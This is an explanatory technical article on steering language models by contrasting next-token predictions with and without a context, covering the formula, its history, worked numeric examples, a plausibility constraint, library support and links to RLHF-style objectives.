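# Steering a language model by contrasting its predictions under two contexts

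## One model read under two contexts: the background

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on all the text in its context, including the question and any instructions, description of the user, or documents. Contrasting contexts can strengthen or weaken the influence of a chosen piece of that text. Software runs the model twice on the same unfinished answer, once with the chosen text and once without it. It subtracts one set of predictions from the other and adds a multiple of the difference back before picking the next token. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

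*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) tests this on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model, with the request "Explain Newton's second law" and the user description "I am a toddler." Without the description, the answer gives F = ma and compares two cars that differ in mass. With it, the answer greets a "little buddy" and talks about pushing a toy car. Adding the difference between the two predictions once more produces an answer that includes giggles and explains that pushing hard with your feet makes you go faster. At three times the difference, the answer describes the law in terms of running around and playing. The answers with a younger tone also leave out some of the physics. In the excerpts printed for the toddler, F = ma appears only in the answer generated without the description.

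Most words in such an answer don't depend on the description of the toddler. Suppose, for illustration, that at one position in the answer, adding the description raises the probability of "toy" from 0.1% to 5%, lowers that of "acceleration" from 10% to 1%, and leaves that of "the" at 20%. "The" is the most likely of the three words in both cases, but the description doesn't affect its probability. "Toy" is still fairly unlikely with the description, but it is fifty times more likely than without it. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore measures the description's effect, which neither probability does alone.

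Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, measured such gaps at each position. In models that build an image from discrete pieces, the predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt differed most in the regions showing what the prompt named, and little in the background. They also noticed that the first piece of a written response commonly has a large gap. That fits the Newton answers, where the opening changes from "Sure" to "Oh, wow!"

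The comparison also has uses besides steering. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the logarithm of the same kind of ratio to score how much a single piece of a prompt matters to a whole response.

### Tokens, logits and the basic formula

A token is a word or part of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). The probabilities over the whole vocabulary at one position form the next-token distribution. To produce them, the network first computes an unrestricted score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. A logit is therefore the token's log-probability plus a constant shared by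 all tokens at that position. The constant cancels in the softmax, so papers on this method can add and subtract logits and log-probabilities interchangeably.

The steering context is the text whose influence we want to increase, and the contrast context is whatever replaces it in the other run. A token's context contrast is its log-probability under the steering context minus its log-probability under the contrast context. With natural logarithms, the invented figures above give about +3.9 for "toy", −2.3 for "acceleration" and 0 for "the".

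When the contrast context is simply nothing, adding up the context contrasts over a whole text y gives its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the context c. Sia, DeLucia and Duh (2023), in *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation*, write out the identity:

PMI(y; c) = log [p(y, c) / (p(y) p(c))] = log p(y|c) − log p(y)

In the Newton case, both runs include the request, so p(y) is the probability of the answer given the request alone. The middle expression is symmetric in y and c, so if the context makes a text fifty times more likely, the text also makes the context fifty times more likely. A word with a high contrast is therefore strong evidence for the context.

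The steering formula adds a multiple of the contrast to the ordinary log-probability of each token:

score = log p(with context) + α × (log p(with context) − log p(without context))

A softmax over the scores gives the steered distribution, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the added term vanishes, leaving ordinary prompting. At α = −1 the two terms with the context cancel, and the model answers as if the prompt had not mentioned a toddler. At α = 1 the shift is applied twice, so "toy" gets its factor of fifty once from ordinary prompting and again from the added term, before the softmax rescales everything to sum to one. Some papers measure the strength from the contrast context instead and call it the guidance scale γ, which equals 1 + α.

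Values between −1 and 0 weaken the context's effect. Values below −1 push the answer past neutral, away from the context, and it is much less clear where the answer should end up. At −3, the toddler's answer became something like an encyclopedia entry. But when He and colleagues used the description "I got a D- in elementary school science", the answer at −3 called Newton's second law "the law of torque" and described rotating objects. There are apparently several ways to make an answer less like one for someone who did badly in school science, whereas making it less like one for a toddler has a fairly natural meaning.

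### From a distribution to a word

A decoding rule chooses a token from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax. A T below 1 concentrates probability on the leading tokens, a T above 1 evens the probabilities out, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. Under any of these rules, the software appends the chosen token to the answer in both runs, so the answer so far is always the same under both contexts.

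Even a small probability of drawing an implausible token matters in a long sample. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that leaves 3% of its probability on implausible tokens. Over 500 tokens, a sampler is almost certain to draw at least one of them, and the model then predicts every later token from a context that includes the mistake. A steering formula can make this worse if it multiplies the probabilities of some rare tokens by large factors, so most practical versions also restrict which tokens can be sampled.

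Two measures describe distributions as a whole. Entropy, −Σ p log p, says how spread out one distribution is. It is zero when a single token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log (P/Q)

The KL divergence between two predictions P and Q is zero only when they are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. If P is the prediction under the steering context and Q the prediction under the contrast context, the KL divergence is the average context contrast, with each token weighted by its probability under the steering context. Li, Kallidromitis and their coauthors computed this divergence at each position.

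Steering can also closely resemble a change of temperature. If the model gave every token equal probability under the contrast context, the subtraction would carry no information about that context, and the formula would reduce to ordinary prompting at temperature 1/(1 + α). Predictions under real contrast contexts are far from uniform, but some of the effect of a higher α on an answer may still be sharpening, which a lower temperature would produce without a second run.

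### Why ordinary prompting leaves something to steer

The steering context is often a system prompt. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that chat models usually receive text in labelled roles, starting with a system role that holds instructions the user neither writes nor sees. His example tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate.

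A system prompt describes a behaviour but has no setting for how strongly the model should commit to it. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is playing a six-year-old but still answers 1,538 degrees Celsius when asked for the melting point of iron. They attribute this to the later stages of training, which reward helpful and knowledgeable answers and leave a habit that a one-line description does not overcome. Their version of the method subtracts the prediction under a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", from the prediction under the role prompt to isolate what the role adds.

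### Where the method came from

The subtraction is older than today's chat models. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to make early neural chatbots' replies less bland. Their baseline, trained on film subtitles, ranked "I don't know" as its top reply to "How old are you?" and put "Twenty-five" far down the list. "I don't know" is a likely reply to almost anything, so they scored each reply by its log-probability given the message minus a weighted log-probability of the reply on its own. They called this maximum mutual information, after a criterion that speech recognition researchers had used since the 1980s. They applied it only when generating replies, so that they could change the weight without retraining the model.

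On Twitter conversations, the number of distinct word pairs, as a share of all generated words, rose from 10.7% to 17.5%. But subtracting the probability of a reply on its own penalises fluent replies as well as dull ones, so some of the output was ungrammatical. The fix was to apply the penalty to the first few words only. Sia and colleagues credit this work with popularising contrastive objectives for text generation.

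Seven years later, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted the predictions of a small, weak model from those of a large, strong one. Small models repeat themselves and become incoherent more often than large ones, so the difference should favour whatever the large model does better. In the paper's example, the large model tends to repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", while the subtraction favours "1961", which is correct but has a probability of only 0.1. The method also discards tokens that are far less probable under the large model than its most probable token, a rule this reference calls the plausibility constraint.

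A parallel line of work began with image generators, where early guidance methods used a separate classifier to push an image towards its caption. In 2022 Ho and Salimans removed the classifier and compared the image model's own predictions with and without the caption, a technique called classifier-free guidance. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted it. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied it to text in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* and reported gains on many but not all of their benchmarks. Developers have to train an image model for this technique by sometimes leaving out the caption. Sanchez and colleagues argue that a language model needs no special training, because it can continue any text, including text with the prompt removed.

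That argument is stronger for raw language models than for chat models, which are trained on prompts that contain an instruction. Li and colleagues raise this difficulty in their 2026 credit-assignment paper, and also observe that guidance has become standard for images but is not widely used for language models.

### Context contrast, model contrast and activation steering

Model contrast subtracts a weaker model's predictions to bring out what size or training adds, while context contrast uses the same model on both sides to bring out what a piece of text adds. Both use the same arithmetic and are easy to combine. Li, Holtzman and their coauthors point out that using one model on both sides, with less context on the subtracted side, gives the 2015 chatbot objective. In their experiments, the weaker model was smaller and also saw less of the preceding text, and they list the shortened context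 among the likely reasons coherence improved. Their main results are therefore poor evidence for either kind of contrast on its own.

Activation steering edits a network's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its logits, usually by adding a vector that represents some behaviour. Dong and colleagues object that this needs access to the model's internals, often needs a preliminary search for the right vector, and does not always generalise. Context contrast needs only the output probabilities and a second prompt in plain language. How much access that requires is a little unsettled, because He and colleagues count commercial models as eligible if their interface returns log-probabilities, while Dong and colleagues ran only models with downloadable weights. Context contrast also requires a second run of the model for every token.

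Context contrast does not evaluate the result it produces. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that the shift caused by a system prompt measures how sensitive the model is to the prompt, not whether a given token satisfies it. If the model has misunderstood an instruction, a larger α should amplify the misunderstanding.

### Rewards learned from people

Such a judgment usually comes from a reward model, a network that gives an answer a single score. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which one they prefer, and fit the scores r so that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a lead of two points means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

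Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a model to follow requests, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, and finally have the language model generate answers and adjust its weights towards those that score well. The reward only approximates what people want, so optimising for it too strongly makes the language model's answers worse. A common safeguard is KL-regularised training, which penalises the language model's KL divergence from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage.

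Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, and takes as the reward of an answer

β × log (p(answer) under the model in training / p(answer) under the reference model)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. This is an implicit reward, since it comes from a ratio of two probabilities and no network was built to output it. The context contrast is also the logarithm of such a ratio. But DPO compares two models on one prompt and learns from human choices, while the context contrast compares two prompts in one model and involves no human choices beyond the wording of the prompts.

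## Computing a steered token, step by step

To steer an answer, the software first builds two inputs from the same request. One contains the steering context, the other contains the contrast context, and both stop where the model's answer should begin. With a chat model, this means filling in the chat template twice, with the same user message but a different system prompt. The software then repeats these steps for every token of the answer:

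1. Run the model on both inputs, each followed by the answer so far.
2. Convert the two sets of logits into log-probabilities.
3. Add α times their difference to the log-probabilities under the steering context.
4. Discard tokens that are too unlikely under the steering context.
5. Apply the temperature and the softmax, and draw one token.
6. Append that token to the answer in both inputs.

The loop ends when it draws the token that marks the end of an answer, or when it reaches a length limit. In pseudocode:

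```
a = chat_format(steering_context, request)
b = chat_format(contrast_context, request)
answer = []

repeat:
    s = log_softmax(model(a + answer))    # steering context
    c = log_softmax(model(b + answer))    # contrast context
    score = s + alpha * (s - c)
    score[s < max(s) + log(threshold)] = -infinity
    token = draw(softmax(score / temperature))
    append token to answer
until token ends the answer, or answer is too long
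```

If each run drew its own token instead of sharing one, the answers would soon differ, and the difference in predictions would reflect the different answers as well as the different contexts. The end-of-answer token gets a steered score like any other, so steering can change an answer's length as well as its wording.

The calls to log_softmax don't affect which token the loop picks, because each call shifts the logits of all tokens by the same amount. They do matter for recording the context contrast, because the difference between the two runs' raw logits includes a constant that changes from one position to the next.

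If the answer already exists, one pass per context is enough, because the model can predict every position of a known text at once. He et al. use this to find the steering strength that best explains a finished statement. They can't sum over every possible strength, so they compute how probable the statement would be at each of a fixed set of candidates and compare the results.

### Converting between the published formulas

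Step 3 appears in several forms across papers. In the table, s and c are a token's log-probabilities under the steering context and the contrast context.

| Formula | Where it appears | Relation to α | Ordinary prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + α(s − c) | Dong and colleagues | α | α = 0 |
| s + λ(s − c) | He and colleagues | λ = α | λ = 0 |
| c + γ(s − c) | Sanchez and colleagues | γ = 1 + α | γ = 1 |
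| s − w·c | the 2015 chatbot objective | w = α/(1 + α), same ranking | w = 0 |
| s − c | Li and colleagues | limit as α grows, same ranking | none |

The first three formulas give identical distributions when their settings match. The weighted subtraction from 2015 ranks tokens in the same order as the α formula, because its scores are the α formula's scores divided by 1 + α. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1. Dividing the scores flattens the distribution as a temperature of 1 + α would, so the two formulas pick the same token under greedy decoding but give different probabilities when sampling.

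No finite α reproduces the pure ratio in the last row. The α formula always gives s a weight one greater than c, so some of the ordinary log-probability remains. The pure ratio weights them equally, so a token's own likelihood drops out. *Contrastive Decoding* also sets a temperature τ for the subtracted model alone. When the software chooses one token at a time, this is equivalent to giving s a weight of 1 and subtracting c with a weight of 1/τ, so τ = 2 gives the same ranking as α = 1. The paper's experiments used τ = 1 with one family of models and τ = 0.5 with another. The lower value gives c twice the weight of s, which is a higher ratio than any α can produce.

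Papers also use the same symbol for different quantities. In *Contrastive Decoding*, α is the threshold of the plausibility constraint, so its recommended value of 0.1 is not a steering strength.

*Context Steering* contains an inconsistency that could mislead someone implementing it. Its token rule, s + λ(s − c), makes a token's probability proportional to

p(without context) × [p(with context) / p(without context)]^(1 + λ)

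but the formula that the paper prints for a whole text has the exponent λ. At λ = 0, the printed formula would give the answer without the context, whereas the paper defines λ = 0 as ordinary prompting with it. The Newton answers agree with the token rule: at λ = 0 the model already addresses a "little buddy", and at λ = −1 it ignores the toddler. The exponent should therefore be 1 + λ. A program based on the printed formula would do no steering at all at a setting of 1.

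### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with the invented probabilities in the second and third columns. The ratio is the probability with the context divided by the probability without it. We get the steered distribution by multiplying each token's with-context probability by its ratio raised to the power α, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

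| Token | With context | Without context | Ratio | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 2 with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.60000 | 0.83 | 0.269 | 0.026 | 0.111 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.10000 | 3.00 | 0.581 | 0.206 | 0.861 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.29999 | 0.66 | 0.085 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100.00 | 0.065 | 0.761 | 0 |

Steering should favour B, because B is plausible and the context makes it three times as likely. At α = 1, B does overtake A, but D's probability also rises, from one in a thousand under ordinary prompting to about one in fifteen. At α = 2, D has about three quarters of the probability, and choosing by the ratio alone selects D.

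With greedy decoding, the choice changes from A to B at a strength of about 0.4, and from B to D at about 1.6. D overtakes B without any change in the context, because each increase in α boosts D, with its ratio of 100, more than B, with its ratio of 3. This eventually makes up for D's low starting point. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and a few of them can have very large ratios by accident.

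Li and colleagues found a case like this when subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. In their passage about Hawaii, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it about 8 in a hundred trillion. The log-ratio was 10.6, the highest of any token and far above that of the correct token, "1961".

### The plausibility constraint

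The plausibility constraint removes tokens like these. With one model and two contexts, it discards any token whose probability under the steering context is below a set fraction of the top token's. *Contrastive Decoding* usually sets this fraction to 0.1. In the example, A has the top probability, 0.50, so the cutoff is 0.05. D falls below it, and at α = 2 the other three tokens have final probabilities of 0.111, 0.861 and 0.028.

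The cutoff scales with the top token's probability. If that probability is 0.05, every token with a probability of at least 0.005 stays in. If it is above about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so steering has no effect at that position. The cutoff also solves another problem with the pure ratio. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio was close to zero and worse continuations scored higher. With the cutoff, "orn" is the only candidate left. The α formula is less prone to this error because it keeps part of the ordinary log-probability, but a large enough α can still cause it.

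The constraint also limits steering to tokens that are already fairly likely under the steering context. In the invented toddler example, "the" had a probability of 20%, so the cutoff would be 2%. "Toy", at 5%, would pass. If the description had raised it only to 1%, the constraint would have removed it, however large its ratio. A lower threshold keeps more such words, but also more tokens whose ratios are high by accident. A fair baseline should include the constraint, because it changes sampled answers even at α = 0 and can produce gains on its own.

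Ordinary sampling filters are no substitute if they run after the subtraction. A common one, min-p, also removes tokens below a set fraction of the top token's probability. In vLLM, an open library for serving models to many users, the sampler applies min-p after any adjustment that could change the top token, according to vLLM's *Logits Processors*. Min-p would therefore act on the steered probabilities. With a fraction of 0.1, it would keep D at α = 1, because D's probability of 0.065 is more than a tenth of B's 0.581. At α = 2, it would keep D and B but remove A, the most likely token under ordinary prompting.

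Dong and colleagues' formula has no plausibility constraint. All five models they tested on formatting instructions scored lower at α = 2 than at α = 1. They suggest that strong steering disrupts the text's structure. Unlikely tokens with large ratios may be part of the reason, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

### How much of the effect is plain sharpening

With a uniform contrast context, steering only changes the temperature, because c is then −log V for every token in a vocabulary of V tokens and the score becomes

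s + α(s + log V) = (1 + α)s + α log V

The softmax removes the last term, which leaves a temperature of 1/(1 + α), or 0.5 at α = 1 and about 0.33 at α = 2. In the four-token example, α = 1 with a uniform contrast gives A a probability of 0.659, B 0.237, C 0.104 and D almost zero. The leading token gets further ahead, and the order stays the same.

A real contrast context can change the order of the tokens, as it does when B overtakes A. It also doesn't have to make the distribution sharper. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the four-token distribution is 1.04 under ordinary prompting and 1.06 with the real contrast at α = 1, compared with 0.85 with the uniform one. In the experiments by Sanchez and colleagues, guidance did sharpen predictions on average, with a mean entropy of 4.7 compared with 5.4 for ordinary prompting. They conclude that guidance does more than change the temperature,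 because the top tokens also changed places. This reordering is good evidence that guidance does something besides sharpening, but we can't tell from it how much of any improvement in the answers comes from each effect.

Temperature never changes which token is most likely, so sharpening alone cannot change a greedy answer. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0) in all their experiments, which rules out sharpening as an explanation for their gains. It also counts against one of their hypotheses, that on formatting instructions the method works as a "sharpener" that overcomes random errors in generation, since greedy decoding has no random draws. For sampled answers, a simple check is to compare the method with ordinary prompting at a temperature of 1/(1 + α) and see how much of the gain remains.

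### Computation and memory

Sanchez and colleagues estimate that the second run roughly doubles the computation for each token, as do Dong and colleagues. Model contrast can add much less computation. When Li and colleagues subtracted the predictions of a 125-million-parameter model from those of a 13-billion-parameter model, the smaller model added very little to the running time.

Context contrast also uses more memory because it needs two key-value caches. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the software doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. The answer's tokens are the same in both runs, but their stored results depend on everything that came before them, including the context. The runs can therefore share stored results only for text that precedes the first difference between the inputs. A system prompt usually comes at the beginning,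 so if the two system prompts differ, there is almost nothing to share. Dong and colleagues mention cache sharing as a possible future saving, but with different system prompts, most of that saving would probably have to come from an approximation.

Steering takes less compute and memory when the steering context is a long document and the contrast context is empty, because the second run then has a much shorter input to process and a smaller cache.

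Waiting time is easier to reduce than total computation. Within each step, neither run depends on the other, so one GPU can process both as a batch, or two GPUs can process one each. vLLM's *CFG-Parallel Guide* reports that splitting the runs across GPUs makes guided generation about 1.8 times as fast for diffusion models, which generate images and video. A language model has to combine the two results before it can choose each token, and the communication between GPUs may reduce the speedup.

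### What a hosted model would have to provide

Running a model locally gives the logits for the whole vocabulary at every step. A hosted interface may return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. This is a problem for context contrast because the tokens with the largest contrasts are likely with the context and unlikely without it, so they are the ones most often missing from the list returned without the context.

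If an interface returned only the top two tokens in the example, we would see A and B with the context, and A and C without it. We would know only that B's probability without the context is at most 0.10001, the amount left after A and C, so its ratio is at least about 3. This bound is almost exact here because D accounts for so little of the remainder. With a full vocabulary, the bound could be far from the true ratio.

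The plausibility constraint helps because the software needs contrast probabilities only for the tokens that pass it. If the cutoff is 0.05 and the top token has a probability of 0.50, at most eleven tokens can pass. The interface would still have to report the probabilities of those tokens under the contrast context, either by returning a long enough list or by scoring tokens that the caller supplies.

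The interface must also be able to continue an unfinished answer, because the caller chooses each token and sends the extended answer back under both contexts. A 500-token answer would take 1,000 requests unless several tokens can be predicted per request. Access to log-probabilities, the condition that He and colleagues set, is therefore not enough to make the method practical. Anyone using a hosted model should first check how many log-probabilities it returns, whether it can score supplied tokens and whether it accepts unfinished answers.

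### Support in open software

The simplest way to use the method is through Transformers, a widely used open library for running models from the company Hugging Face, which has it built in. According to the library's documentation as of May 2026, the `guidance_scale` setting is the guidance scale γ, so 1 turns steering off and 2 corresponds to α = 1. The user passes the contrast input as `negative_prompt_ids`, and the library handles the second run and its cache.

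If the user doesn't supply a negative prompt, the library uses only the last token of the prompt as the contrast input, which drops the request along with the steering context. In the Newton example, the subtraction would then amplify the effects of both the physics question and the toddler description. To amplify only the description's effect, the user has to pass the request, in its full chat format, as the negative prompt.

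The documentation includes a demonstration with GPT-2, an early language model. The prompt is "Today, a dragon flew over Paris, France," and the negative prompt is "A very happy event happened,". At a scale of 2, the model continues with a report of at least 130 deaths. At 0, it continues with "and I'm very happy to be here", because the prediction then comes entirely from the negative prompt. A higher scale usually lowers the quality of the text, according to the documentation.

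The built-in version has no setting for a plausibility constraint. Adding one requires writing either a custom logits processor, which is a function that changes the scores before sampling, or the whole generation loop. The `output_logits` option, described in Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, returns the unprocessed scores of every token in the vocabulary at each step. Comparing them with the processed scores shows where steering changed the choice. The chat program SillyTavern also offers a guidance scale and negative prompts, and a scale of 1 also turns guidance off there.

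Serving software is harder to adapt. As of November 2026, vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* explains how users can add their own processors, but a processor receives logits that the engine has already computed and does not run the model under a second context. One workaround is to submit the two inputs as separate requests and have the processor combine their rows of logits. The processor would have to find the right rows at every step, because vLLM reorders them, and keep both requests at the same point in the answer. It would also have to give both requests the same token, for instance by drawing the token itself and masking all others in both rows.

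vLLM loads these processors only when it starts, so a user can't add one for a single request, and its developers warn that the interface may still change. NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing* provides a common interface for custom processors, with adapters for vLLM and two other serving engines, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang. This could save rewriting the processor for each engine, though the user would still have to arrange the second run.

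## What the contrast optimises over a whole answer

The steering loop adjusts one token at a time. To see what it does to an answer as a whole, we can compare it with KL-regularised training. Suppose we want a distribution q over complete answers that earns a high reward r on average but stays close to what the model would ordinarily write under the steering context c. We would then maximise

E_q[r(y)] − β × KL(q ‖ p(·|c))

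Here E_q is the average over answers drawn from q, and β is the price of moving away from ordinary prompting. As before, both p(y|c) and p(y) include the request, and only the first includes c. The best q is

q*(y) = p(y|c) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check this by substituting q* back in. For any q, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(q‖q*), and since a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, nothing beats q = q*. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, call this an exponentially tilted distribution. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

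Now let the reward be the PMI between the answer and the context, log p(y|c) − log p(y). The exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves

q*(y) ∝ p(y|c) × [p(y|c) / p(y)]^(1/β)

This is the steering formula with complete answers in place of tokens and α = 1/β. A steering strength of 2 corresponds to a penalty of 0.5, so stronger steering means a smaller penalty for departing from ordinary prompting. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) uses the same reward to train a model towards this kind of optimum.

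This reward favours answers that reveal the context, whether or not they are correct or well written. Only the KL penalty keeps them plausible under the model. As β approaches zero, the optimum comes to depend on the ratio alone, which was highest for the implausible token D in the four-token example.

We could also measure the divergence from the model without the context. The same reward then gives p(y) × [p(y|c)/p(y)]^(1/β), so 1/β is now the guidance scale γ. At β = 1 the p(y) terms cancel and the optimum is p(y|c), so an ordinary prompted model already maximises this reward under a divergence penalty of weight 1.

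### A two-token example

The derivation is exact for complete answers, but the loop doesn't sample from q*. Suppose every answer has two tokens. The first is a or b, each with probability 0.5 under both contexts. The second is x or z. After a, x has probability 0.9 with the context and 0.1 without it. After b, x and z each have probability 0.5 under both contexts. At α = 1 the results are as follows.

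| Answer | With context | Without context | Steered token by token | Whole-answer optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a x | 45% | 5% | 49.9% | 88.9% |
| a z | 5% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| b x | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.5% |
| b z | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.5% |

The answer "a x" is nine times as likely with the context as without it, so the optimum puts most of its probability on that answer and starts with "a" 89% of the time. Token-by-token steering starts with "a" 50% of the time. The model predicts the same first-token probabilities under both contexts, so the contrast there is zero and raising α has no effect on the first token.

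With natural logarithms, the objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) is 0.88 for ordinary prompting, 1.05 for token-by-token steering and 1.52 for the optimum. Token-by-token steering therefore achieves about a quarter of the possible gain over ordinary prompting in this example. It would achieve the full gain in an example where the first token carried all of the contrast.

The difference is a sum over continuations. To sample from the optimum one token at a time, the software would have to choose token t with a probability proportional to

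p(t|c) × [p(t|c) / p(t)]^α × F(t)

where F(t) adds up p(z|c) × [p(z|c) / p(z)]^α over every possible continuation z after t. After a, this sum is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1/9, or 8.11. After b it is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. Multiplying the equal starting probabilities by 8.11 and 1 gives the 89%.

Ordinary steering leaves out F(t) because it rescales the scores to sum to one after each token. This local normalisation removes the difference between the scores after a and those after b, whose total was much smaller. Sanchez and colleagues start from a guidance formula for a whole text and lose the sum when they unroll the formula into a rule for single tokens.

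For a positive α, F(t) is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the predictions for everything that follows are the same under both contexts. So the optimum favours tokens whose continuations depend on the context, even if the context doesn't affect the probability of the tokens themselves. In an explanation of Newton's second law, the word "Imagine" might be equally likely with and without the toddler description, but lead to a toy car with it and a frictionless surface without it. Token-by-token steering would not favour "Imagine", though it would favour "toy" a few words later.

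### Why the missing sum is expensive

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 continuations of 100 tokens. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for rewards learned from people: the sum over the next token is easy to compute because it has one term per vocabulary entry, but the sum over whole answers is intractable.

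The software can estimate the sum by drawing continuations under the steering context and averaging their ratios, each raised to the power α. After token a in the example, nine draws in ten give 9 and the rest give 1/9, so a few draws are enough. But over a long answer, the log-ratios of hundreds of tokens add up, and a handful of rare continuations can dominate the average. Drawing eight continuations for each of ten candidate tokens, at every position of a 500-token answer, would also require generating about 10 million tokens.

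Research on power sampling has studied the same problem more closely. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and renormalises. Whole-answer steering reduces to it when predictions under the contrast context are uniform and the answers have equal length. Sampling at a low temperature applies the same operation one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that power sampling favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while a low temperature favours tokens with many less likely ones. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the two methods differ only by a factor for the expected likelihood of future completions, which disappears at the last token. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) derives a similar lookahead term for models that fill in text in any order, and calls it prohibitive to compute exactly because the number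 of possible suffixes grows exponentially.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared normalising at every token with normalising over complete strings. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two predictions to find people who are both. They then scored 200 completions both ways. The token-level scores put relatively more weight on "a great guy.", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. The string-level scores put relatively more on "Carl Sagan."

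The researchers then compared both scores with the probabilities under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The string-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, and the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which was not statistically significant. This difference is large, so the normalisation can matter a great deal. But the experiment used one pair of prompts and very short completions, and it multiplied two predictions, whereas steering divides one by the other. It therefore doesn't establish how much the normalisation matters for a steered answer of several paragraphs.

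### Linear Alignment and Amulet optimise each token separately

Two methods derive context contrast from the theory of reward training. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual objective, high reward with limited divergence from the original model, and applies it to one token position at a time. It approximates value as a linear function of the logits near the original logits. The best change is then a single step along the gradient of the value, which can be taken without training.

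That leaves the gradient, which would normally require a reward model. The paper defines it as the difference between the model's output with and without a description of the preference, but the derivation doesn't justify this definition. The step is good if the contrast points towards what the user values, but the mathematics would work equally well for a contrast that pointed elsewhere. In the derivation, the length of the step depends only on the permitted divergence, while in the α formula a position with no contrast gets no shift. In practice, Gao and colleagues set the weight by hand.

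*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single step with repeated updates. For each token, it starts from the prediction under the preference prompt. Each update rewards candidate tokens for their log-probability in the current version of the prediction minus their log-probability without the preference, and penalises divergence from the starting prediction and from the previous version. The updates have a closed-form solution, so they take little compute.

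Each update in the published rule takes a weighted mixture of the two original sets of log-probabilities and returns another mixture of the same two. After any number of updates, the result is the log-probabilities under the preference prompt plus a multiple of the context contrast. The multiple depends only on Amulet's settings and the number of updates, so it is the same for every token at every position. With the paper's recommended settings, it is about 0.95 after one update and about 4.6 after 60. Amulet with 60 updates is therefore the α formula with a steering strength of about 4.6, and the software could compute that number once and skip the updates.

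Much of Amulet's advantage over Linear Alignment may therefore be a difference in strength. Zhang, Bai and their coauthors tested 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference, and scored the answers with a reward model. Amulet had the highest score in 75% of the combinations and Linear Alignment in 20%. On requests for creative answers, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.34 with an ordinary preference prompt, 0.43 with Linear Alignment and 0.56 with Amulet. Most runs did best between 40 and 80 updates, which corresponds to strengths of roughly 4.2 to 4.9. They got worse with more updates, which in terms of the α formula means the steering had become too strong. The paper suggests that too many updates overfit an approximate measure of the preference.

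Neither method includes the sum over continuations. Amulet omits it by design and contrasts this with RLHF, which maximises the reward accumulated over a whole answer.

### Ranking complete answers

The sum is needed only to choose a token before the rest of the answer exists. Once an answer is complete, its PMI is the total of its context contrasts, and comparing two answers doesn't require Z, which is the same for both. So one remedy is to write several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

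Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, do this with the score

(1 − λ) log p(y) + λ log p(y | preference)

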